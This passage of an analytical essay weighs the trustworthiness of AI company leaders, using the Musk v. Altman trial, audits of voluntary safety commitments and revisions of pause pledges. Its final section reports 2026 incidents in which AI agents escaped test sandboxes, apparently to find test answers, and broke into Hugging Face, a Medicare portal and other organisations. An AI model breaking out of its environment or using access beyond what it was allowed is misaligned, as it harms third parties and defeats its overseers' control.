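| Altman subtly retaliated after Murati criticised him | Screenshots from Murati | Diane Yoon, who had attended their meetings |
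| The start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, who was passing on what Brad Lightcap had told her | Lightcap |

When Eddy asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said that it hadn't occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati. The last accusation in the table had passed through two people before it reached him, and Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator and was better placed to know, has contradicted it. Graham wrote in 2024 that Y Combinator had not fired Altman, and had only told him that it would need someone else to run it if he was going to work full-time at OpenAI.

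Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation. He also called the board's process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. But he didn't withdraw the memo. When Eddy asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view of the safety review, he said no. At the trial he said he had changed sides in 2023 to try to keep the company from being destroyed, which doesn't imply that he had decided Altman was honest.

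Sutskever had little financial reason to attack OpenAI. His stake in the company had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But he now runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, and part of his complaint was that Altman had undermined him personally. He is a credible witness to what Altman told him and to senior people's distrust of Altman. Most of the rest of his evidence is only as reliable as Murati's account.

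### The witnesses at the trial

Murati's testimony was therefore important, and the jurors watched it on video. Molo's side asked whether, by the autumn of 2023, she had thought Altman was honest. After a long pause, she said "Not always", according to a Reuters report in The Standard. She added that he had undermined her work and pitted executives against one another. She had worked with him directly, so her knowledge of these points was first-hand.

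Toner also testified by video. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quoted her as saying there was "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal. She described a pattern of behaviour involving his "honesty and candor" and his resistance to the board's oversight. As a director, she could observe how he dealt with the board, but she said that Sutskever approaching her was a starting point for the decision. McCauley also testified to concerns about Altman's truthfulness.

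While cross-examining Altman, Molo cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who had said that Altman misled or lied to people. Their accusations are weaker evidence together if the witnesses learned about the same events from one another. Murati supplied Sutskever with screenshots, Sutskever gave them to Toner and McCauley, and all four appeared in the case. Suppose, for illustration, that one independent accusation has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of dishonesty. Eight would have a combined ratio of 256 and would raise a 50% suspicion to 99.6%. If the eight witnesses had only three independent sources between them, the combined ratio would be 8 and the suspicion would rise to 89%. Musk's accusation probably deserves a lower ratio than the others because he owns a competitor.

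Altman said he disagreed with the testimony that depicted him as dishonest: "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." A dishonest person could say the same, so his statement is almost no evidence. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, accused Musk's team of "character assassination", and his side pointed out that the great majority of the staff had signed the letter asking for Altman back.

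Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, gave more useful support because he spoke from firsthand knowledge, although he works for Altman. He testified that in all his direct experiences with Altman, "I feel that he's been honest with me." This is good evidence that Altman doesn't lie to everyone. It doesn't contradict Murati's "Not always", because a leader can be truthful with most of his staff and mislead a few people whose agreement he needs.

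The two sides also disagreed about Altman's investments. Documents showed he had billions of dollars in companies that worked with OpenAI. He said he generally stood aside when there might be a conflict of interest, and that he did not believe he had misled people in business. Taylor, now the chairman, testified that Altman had been forthright about these interests and had sent a note listing them before the board updated its policy on conflicts. Taylor spoke from direct knowledge, but only about the period after Altman's return, when Altman knew people were watching him.

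One of the more revealing exhibits is a private memo that Murati wrote to Altman about his leadership in September 2022. She complained that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos, and that OpenAI talked about focus but its approach was to "do-everything and do it fast". She wrote the memo only for Altman, more than a year before his dismissal, so she had no board or jury to persuade. It is evidence about his competence as a manager rather than his honesty, but the accident claim also depends on competence.

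### Musk's own wish for control

The trial also produced testimony about Musk, the plaintiff. He said he sued because Altman and Brockman had deceived him, and that it was "not OK to steal a charity". According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Altman and OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a non-profit forever, and that Musk sued because he couldn't have sole control of it.

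Altman testified that the other founders once asked Musk what would happen to OpenAI if he controlled it and then died. Altman recalled Musk answering that control should perhaps "pass to my children", and called this a "particularly hair-raising moment". He also said that Musk had repeatedly tried to have his car company, Tesla, absorb OpenAI, and that Musk trusted only himself to make decisions whose merits were not obvious to others.

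Altman was a defendant whose job was at stake, and he and Musk had both wanted to be chief executive, so his testimony alone is weak evidence. But the founders' 2017 emails record the same fear of Musk's control. Sutskever, who had admired Musk as an entrepreneur, testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". Sutskever is the most persuasive witness because he accused both men, so he can't simply have been trying to help one of them win.

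Altman told the court that the founders didn't think any one person should control artificial general intelligence, "no matter how good their intents are". The philosopher Philip Pettit similarly objects to unchecked power even when the person holding it means well. The founders' principle applies to Altman as much as to Musk, and if they were right, a trial about which of the two was more honest could not have shown who should be in charge.

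### The verdict

Musk's two main claims were that Altman and Brockman had misused money given for a charitable purpose (breach of charitable trust) and had profited from it unfairly (unjust enrichment). He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. He wanted as much as $150 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman removed from the leadership.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of discussion, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The law allows three years for a claim about a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk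 said he didn't understand the full extent of the change at OpenAI until 2023, and OpenAI replied that he should have known much earlier.

The jurors had to decide first whether the claims were filed too late, and to stop there if they were. They found that the claims were too late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or whether anyone had profited unfairly. The jury was only advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have disagreed, but she adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported her saying that there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", which was about the timing.

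The verdict is not evidence for or against Altman's trustworthiness, because a juror could have voted for OpenAI whether they thought him a habitual liar or perfectly honest. Some statements made during the trial nevertheless make the verdict sound like a ruling on his character. *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the judge said the case came down to whom the jurors believed, and that Molo told them in closing that OpenAI couldn't win if they didn't believe Altman.

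Both sides made claims that the jury had not ruled on. Musk wrote that nobody who had followed the case in detail could doubt that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", and that the only question was when they had done it. Savitt said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

Musk also announced an appeal, calling the result a "calendar technicality", but he couldn't file it immediately because other parts of the lawsuit were unfinished. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal at once. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary that follows the case to 10 August, reports that she had not yet ruled on this request and that he had not filed a notice of appeal. The headline of The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI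 loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) suggests that he already had. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) recorded a notice of appeal in July, but in a separate dispute, in which Musk's company accuses OpenAI of stealing secrets about data centres.

The unfinished part of the case concerns competition law, including whether OpenAI and Microsoft made agreements that shut out rivals. The judge has expressed doubts about these claims because AI companies compete so fiercely. OpenAI has also brought claims against Musk and xAI, who deny them. The judge has appointed a mediator to seek a settlement of the whole case. These proceedings are unlikely to decide whether Altman told his colleagues the truth.

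### How much of it concerned safety

Most of the alleged falsehoods were about business or relations between executives. They concerned who would run research at OpenAI, what Altman had told one colleague about another, whether he had been open about his investments and whether he had misled Musk about the non-profit. The clearest exception concerned safety. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Kwon thought a model called GPT-4 Turbo had to go through OpenAI's deployment safety board, a group that reviewed models before release.

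If that is true, it is the kind of lie the accident claim is about, because it could let a company skip a check. But Sutskever heard the story only from Murati. He testified that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had been for or against it. To connect the episode to a catastrophe, one would also need to show that the company skipped the review because of the lie, that the review would have found something serious, and that the company would then have held the model back. The testimony showed none of this, and GPT-4 Turbo caused no disaster.

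Sutskever drew a broader connection, saying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. A sensible argument for this is that executives who don't trust their boss share less with one another, so a warning may get lost, as one did before the *Challenger* launch. Directors who can't rely on their chief executive also can't reliably oversee safety, even if every lie they have caught so far was about something else. WilmerHale's finding doesn't refute this argument, because the lawyers were describing why the old board acted, and a board can fire someone for a lack of candour without having a particular unsafe product in mind.

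The link between dishonest leadership and catastrophe remains hypothetical. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the judge had made clear early on that she didn't want a debate about AI's dangers. The lawyers therefore had little opportunity to connect a lie to a risk. The testimony is fairly strong evidence that several people who worked closely with Altman found him less than honest, but weak evidence about how he would behave if the truth about a dangerous system threatened a release.

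### The companies nobody sued

The public knows all this about OpenAI because one of its founders became a rival and could afford years of litigation. No lawsuit has produced a comparable record about Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and their leaders might look better or worse if one did.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a rival's lawyers, given thousands of internal documents and three weeks in court, would find testimony this damaging against about 95% of unusually dishonest chief executives, but also against about 60% of ordinary ones. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1.6, so someone who initially thought it 50% likely that Altman was unusually dishonest for his profession should raise that to about 61%. The replacement test depends on how Altman compares with other technology executives, because his most likely replacement is one of them.

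Sutskever said that whoever ends up in charge of artificial general intelligence will, with very few exceptions, probably be very good at power, and that the choice will be "like choosing between different politicians". He thought it would be very hard for someone who might be called a saint to reach that position, but worth trying. If he is right, a board that dismisses an untrustworthy leader will often end up with a similar one.

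The case also included some testimony about other companies. Sutskever testified that in the days after the dismissal, OpenAI's directors and Anthropic discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He didn't know which side had proposed it. He remembered Dario and Daniela Amodei on a call at which Anthropic's side expressed excitement but also raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. The fact that Anthropic's leaders considered running their largest competitor suggests that they, too, were open to having much more power. It doesn't prove bad faith, since they may have thought OpenAI would be safer in their hands. Musk conceded in cross-examination that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own, and said that using other companies' models this way was general practice in the industry.

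Some of the evidence that makes OpenAI look worse comes from outside the lawsuit, however. Its board accused Altman of a lack of candour three months before Musk first sued, and no other leading developer's board has publicly said the same of its chief executive. The lack of a similar accusation is weaker evidence at Meta and xAI, because Zuckerberg's votes protect him from Meta's directors and Musk controls xAI, so either board could do little if it lost confidence in its leader. Hassabis and Dario Amodei have less protection, so it counts modestly in their favour.

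## Audits of the promises companies have made

Musk's lawsuit produced evidence only about the company he sued. Auditors can ask the same questions of many companies, but those without legal powers depend mostly on what the companies publish. Written promises suit audits because nobody has to rely on a colleague's memory of a private conversation.

### The commitments to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect their models' weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated content, publish reports on what their models could do, study risks to society, and help with problems such as cancer and climate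 change. The White House did not set up a system to check whether they kept these promises.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Each yes supported by a company's documents earned it a point. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

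One of the companies' commitments was to guard their models' weights, because anyone who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Wang and colleagues scored each company out of three, asking whether it had security measures specific to the weights, whether it had a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limited access to people who needed it for their jobs. OpenAI got two points for describing a secure research environment and a system for controlling access, but the researchers found nothing about insider threats. Anthropic got two for its security practices and its insider-risk programme, but missed the third because its policy didn't specify that its access controls applied to the weights. Microsoft got two, Google and Amazon got one each, and Meta got none.

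The average for this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (A table in the same paper gives 23% and ten zeros, because Palantir gets full marks there even though, as far as the researchers know, it doesn't develop frontier models.) The average over all 30 questions was 53%. OpenAI came top with 25 points, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23, Microsoft with 22, and Amazon and Meta with 20 each. Apple came last with four.

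A zero may mean that a company kept quiet about its practices, not that it broke a promise, so we can't conclude that the companies broke about half of their promises. Only the commitment on public reports obliged them to publish anything, and a company that guards its weights well has some reason not to describe how. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of companies that protect their weights properly publish enough to earn a point, and that 5% of the others do. A careless company is then about 1.4 times as likely as a careful one to get a zero (0.95/0.70), so a zero would raise a 50% suspicion of carelessness to only 58%. Meta's zero is even harder to interpret, because the commitment covers proprietary and unreleased weights, and Meta let anyone download the weights of its flagship model.

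The scores can also overstate how well a company kept its promises. Companies that made no audio or images got full marks for labelling them, so Anthropic's total includes four points for promises that didn't apply to it. When a company's conduct was contradictory, the researchers gave credit for the good part. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with organisations that fight child abuse, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents such abuse from being detected. OpenAI got a point for advancing safety research because it had published a safety framework, though it had disbanded its best-known safety team that May.

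Small differences in the ranking, such as OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic, mean very little. The two researchers initially agreed on 76% of the scores, and two people answering by coin flip would have agreed on about 50%. The gap between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and other companies is much bigger. The six members averaged 74% and the other ten companies averaged 41%, though membership itself earned a company up to two points.

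The researchers have few obvious reasons to favour any company. Two of them have worked on AI policy, Rishi Bommasani on the European Union's code of practice and Kevin Klyman in government. They think companies should have to report on their promises in a standard form, and low scores support that view.

### Two regular indexes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff gathered material on 37 questions and sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the questions as they saw fit. The overall grade is the average of the grades in six areas, on the American scale where an A is worth 4, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth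 0. The table gives the overall grades and the grades in two of the areas. "Existential safety" covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F |
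| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and openly says it publishes the index to put reputational pressure on companies. Two of the 37 questions concern whether a company endorsed a public call for such a ban and whether it answered the institute's own survey. Including them is a little self-serving, but it can't matter much. If all the questions in an area counted equally, those two would decide about one-thirtieth of the overall grade, or 0.13 points, far less than the 2 points by which Anthropic beat xAI. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, but his company, xAI, still received an F.

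A more serious limitation is that the institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. It acknowledges this, and also that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that has good practices but doesn't disclose them. A company that lied skilfully about its safety tests would get a better grade than one that ran the same tests and honestly published embarrassing results. The grades are therefore much stronger evidence of what companies have committed to on paper than of their honesty.

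The other regular index measures only how much developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use the models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, the bottom two disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or their efforts to reduce those risks. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

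Companies' average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 41, down from 58 in 2024. The score fell partly because the researchers made the test harder, changing the questions and raising the standard for several of them. But companies also cooperated less. Of those the researchers approached, 74% agreed to submit a report on themselves in 2024 and 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral both submitted one in 2024 but left the researchers to compile it in 2025. One of the researchers, Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finished the scoring, and his colleague Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions.

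### Promises kept, late and broken

An average can hide how a company handled its most important promise, so it helps to look at some promises individually. A company breaks a promise if it fails to do what it said without first withdrawing the promise. It rewrites a promise if it publicly replaces the promise with a weaker one before acting against the original.

| Promise | Company | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
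| Give a fifth of the computing power it had in July 2023 to research on controlling superintelligence, over four years | OpenAI | Broken, by former staff's account |
| Publish reports on significant new models | Google, for Gemini 2.5 Pro | About three weeks late |
| Publish a final safety framework by 10 May 2025 | xAI | Over three months late |
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Mistral and Z.ai | Broken |
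| Add stronger safeguards as models approach the ability to help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction | Anthropic | Kept in May 2025 |
| Pause if safety measures fall behind | Anthropic | Rewritten in February 2026 |

OpenAI made its promise when it created a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. In May 2024 both men left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and that it was committed to doing it, but he did not address the promised fifth. Fortune then reported, citing several unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

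Leike joined Anthropic later that month, so he had some interest in making OpenAI look bad, but he was also one of the two people best placed to know. In OpenAI's defence, the four years don't end until July 2027, and other teams' work might count. The promise has also become much easier to keep, since a fifth of what OpenAI had in mid-2023 is a small part of what it has now. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the amounts. This case bears more directly on the accident claim than most of the evidence from Musk's trial, because it concerns resources for the problem that might cause a catastrophe.

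Google's lapse was milder. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, when the model was among the most capable in the world, and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. A Google executive told the news site TechCrunch that the company considered the release "experimental" and would publish the document when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of violating its commitments. The White House commitment didn't set a deadline, so Google can say that it complied. But a report on a model's dangers is most useful before millions of people start using the model, and the release was public even if Google considered it an experiment. Wang and colleagues had given Google six points out of seven for public reporting only a few months earlier.

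The next two promises in the table come from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. xAI produced a draft that February and promised a revised version within three months, but didn't publish the framework until 20 August. The Future of Life Institute objects, among other things, that nothing in xAI's framework connects a dangerous test result to a decision about release, which makes the framework's limits "effectively non-binding".

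xAI has had a good deal of criticism for being late, yet Mistral and Z.ai did worse. Both signed in Seoul (Z.ai under its former name, Zhipu), and according to the Future of Life Institute neither had published a framework by June 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba hadn't published one either, but they never promised to. That difference shows why a count of broken promises is a poor measure of character. A company that commits itself to nothing will have a perfect record, and one that makes many specific promises gives its critics more to work with.

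### When the wording decides

Since January 2026, the California law SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking this law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

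OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods. In its view, tests indicated that this model could not.

OpenAI wrote the framework, applied it and then, when someone objected, explained what it meant. That reading may well be what the company originally intended. The allegation against it comes from a campaigning group and is not a legal finding. Such frameworks leave companies plenty of room for interpretation. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the frameworks rarely contain numerical limits, and that OpenAI's lets its leaders override the internal group that advises on safety. The wording gives leaders' judgement more influence, which makes their trustworthiness matter more and untrustworthiness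 harder to prove.

A law that punishes companies for departing from their frameworks may also encourage them to write vaguer ones. The White House study found the same vagueness in promises that governments had negotiated. For example, companies had agreed to "protecting children", but Wang and colleagues could not say what would count as keeping that promise.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, an interviewer put it to Amodei that a cynic would dismiss Anthropic's talk of its mission as marketing. Amodei replied that Anthropic had delayed its first model by about six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was and didn't want to start a race. He also said it was the first developer to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that others had followed within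 months. He contrasted Anthropic's record with the behaviour of some other companies and said that "so far, fingers crossed, I think our commitments have held up pretty well."

The policy dated from September 2023, and its central promise was that Anthropic would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, eleven months after Amodei's remark, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute says the change replaced a pause that Anthropic would make alone with "consideration" of a pause that depends on what competitors do. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

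Amodei's statement was probably fair when he made it, but the pledge to pause had not yet faced a real test. In the same conversation he put Anthropic's models at level two of the company's own danger scale, where the risks are comparable to those of other technologies. He thought they might reach level three that year. At that level, a model could let an unskilled person do things with biological weapons that would otherwise take a doctorate in virology.

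Anthropic kept this promise in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter level-three safeguards as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them. These safeguards cost money and annoy some legitimate users, but unlike a pause, they do not stop a company from selling its product. By early 2026 frontier models were far more capable, so Anthropic was more likely to have to honour its pledge to pause, and it gave up the pledge.

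One would expect that timing whether Anthropic had never meant the promise or had meant it and then found itself in a race where stopping alone looked pointless, as the models of competition predict. Two facts support the second explanation. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic had already warned that it might lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent protections, so the new policy enlarged an exception that careful readers knew about. Version 3.0 also added some obligations. The reviewers rated it the most detailed framework of any company and credited its provisions for outside review of Anthropic's risk reports.

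The same reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. According to one reviewer, OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Unless OpenAI has since removed that clause, its own promise has the kind of qualifier Altman objected to in September 2026, when he complained about companies that promise to be responsible only if their rivals are.

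If these clauses let each company relax its standards when another does, the least careful company can end up setting the standard for all of them. Amodei had told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies followed Anthropic's lead when it published its policy. One reviewer thinks Anthropic has also set an example by retreating, and that this "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

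### Whether it is dishonest to revise a promise openly

To lie is to say something you believe to be false, so a company that promises to pause, means it, and later changes its mind has not lied. Critics who call every abandoned pledge a lie are therefore claiming to know what the company intended when it made each pledge, which the published documents do not show.

However, someone can break a promise without lying. A promise, unlike a forecast of one's own behaviour, gives other people a claim. If I tell a friend that I will probably drive to the airport on Friday, I may change my plans. If I promise to drive her there, only she can release me. Telling her openly on Thursday night that I have changed my mind is no defence, and by then she may have turned down another lift.

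People relied on the companies' pledges in a similar way. Some researchers chose an employer because of its safety commitments, and some legislators may have been less eager to pass laws because the industry appeared to be restraining itself. Neither group can get those years back. The general public relied on the pledges too, and Anthropic could not have asked everyone on Earth to release it from its promise. Requiring everyone's consent would make such a promise impossible to revise, which would be absurd if the company had learned that keeping it would increase the danger.

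It matters what the company said at the start about revising its policy. Anthropic had always published its policy as a document that its board could amend, so nobody could reasonably have thought it was unbreakable. But if a company can amend its pledge to pause whenever a pause becomes inconvenient, it has promised only to pause or to announce that it won't. That promise is still useful, because governments and staff would learn from the announcement that they must look elsewhere for protection, but it is much weaker than the one many people thought they had.

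California law takes roughly this view. Under SB 53 a developer may change its framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the law punishes companies that ignore a framework still in force. By that standard, if the accounts of OpenAI's former staff are right, Anthropic handled its pledge to pause better than OpenAI handled its pledge of computing power. Anthropic announced what it was no longer promising, whereas OpenAI never publicly withdrew its figure, and outsiders learned of the shortfall from former staff.

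Openly revising a promise would still be dishonest if the company had expected from the start to drop it, or if it gave false reasons for the change. Internal messages from 2023 could show whether Anthropic's leaders expected to keep the pledge, but nobody outside the company has seen any. A company can also mislead people by continuing to benefit from the reputation an abandoned promise earned it. For example, it would be misleading for Amodei to repeat his 2025 claim today without mentioning the change.

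### Character or incentives

Four companies, led by Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Zuckerberg, weakened the same promise, though the four men have different reputations and answer to very different owners. If a leader's character decided whether a company kept such a promise, at least one of the four should have kept it intact. This pattern is strong evidence against the misuse and accident claims, and it should make people more confident that incentives matter a great deal.

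It isn't conclusive. OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025, some ten months before Anthropic's change, and a leader who gives way later may be responding to those who already have. The four men may also be more alike than they seem. Sutskever testified that nearly all the people who end up in charge of such companies will be good at gaining power. If he is right, their similar characters could explain why they all failed. A more trustworthy person might have kept the pledge, or might never have made it, knowing how strong the pressure would become.

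The transparency index provides some evidence on whether the same leaders behave differently when circumstances change. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025. Zuckerberg ran Meta throughout that time, and Altman ran OpenAI for all but a few days of it. Their personalities presumably didn't change much in two years, but competition became far more intense. The harder questions can't easily explain the reversal, since all six companies faced them.

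Wan and colleagues nevertheless conclude the opposite, arguing that because scores in 2025 ranged from 14 to 95, transparency mostly reflects how much each company cares about it, not pressures on the whole industry. But their own results make this doubtful. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, including the top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, were much more transparent than the rest. A bank buying an AI system, unlike a teenager using a chatbot, has lawyers who ask where the training data came from. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum all scored in the middle, and the researchers suggest that these companies share an incentive to avoid a bad score but have little incentive to earn a very good one.

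Incentives do not explain the differences between frontier developers as easily. Anthropic and xAI hire from the same pool of researchers, raise money from similar investors and operate under the same American laws, yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers put them two full grades apart. The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all abandoned earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, which again looks like the effect of incentives. But when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance and lost the contract, while xAI has said it will supply the military "without ideological constraints".

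Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of its integrity than its policies are, because refusing meant losing a contract. Anthropic may have expected the refusal to please its staff and customers, however, which would have offset part of the loss. The refusal also doesn't show that Anthropic has close control over how the military uses its models. Amodei conceded that he did not know how the US military had used Anthropic's system in connection with a strike in Iran that reportedly killed about 120 children. He maintained that the use did not violate the company's limits, because a human had made the final decision.

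Even the difference between Anthropic and xAI is evidence about the companies, and not necessarily about the people who run them. Amodei's staff joined because they cared about safety, and many would leave if he stopped caring. A successor would inherit those staff, the company's customers and its published policies. Apart from OpenAI's brief dismissal of Altman, none of the five largest Western developers replaced its head between the promises of 2023 and the summer of 2026, so the audits include no case of a new leader inheriting a predecessor's promises.

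## How companies acted when their own systems went wrong

A company has to respond to an accident at once, without the months it can take to draft a promise. In 2026, AI models from at least four developers broke into other organisations' computers during training or testing. As far as anyone knows, no executive wanted this, but executives and their staff decided whom to tell, how soon, and what to stop.

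Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced on 16 July that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) had attacked it. The company didn't know whose agent it was and had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the attack had come from its own agents. They had escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and gone looking for the answers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

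OpenAI then searched its records and found more cases. In one, an agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into three organisations. Meta and Google had similar cases.

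| Case | When it happened | When the company learned of it | When it told those affected | When the public heard | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
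| Anthropic and three organisations | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July, though it had not reached one of them by 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta | Unknown | By late July, according to its tester | Unknown | August | Meta |
| Google and three companies | May | By late July, according to its tester | Unknown | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal*, then Google |

The tester in the last two rows is Irregular, an Israeli firm that runs security tests for all four developers. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular told Axios it had notified all "relevant labs" in late July. Either company in those rows may have known earlier.

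### How quickly they spoke

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Altman ran the company both times, so a change in leadership can't explain the difference in speed. Hugging Face already knew it had been attacked, and investigators might well have traced the attack to OpenAI, whereas nobody in Australia had noticed anything. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

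This makes it look as though OpenAI was prompt only when it was likely to be caught, though a difference in urgency could also explain it. The Hugging Face case was an emergency, and OpenAI's agents were still active inside its own network on 19 July. The Medicare breach was almost two months old when OpenAI found it in a review of billions of runs. Kwon said his colleagues had wanted to understand the facts first. But OpenAI could have sent a two-line warning while it investigated, and when it did write, it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), Kwon apologised and called the response "not good enough".

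The Australian government was responsible for part of the remaining delay. Government documents released in November show that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't open the email until the next afternoon and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach five days later, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026). The agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The fortnight between the email and the announcement is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI was secretive.

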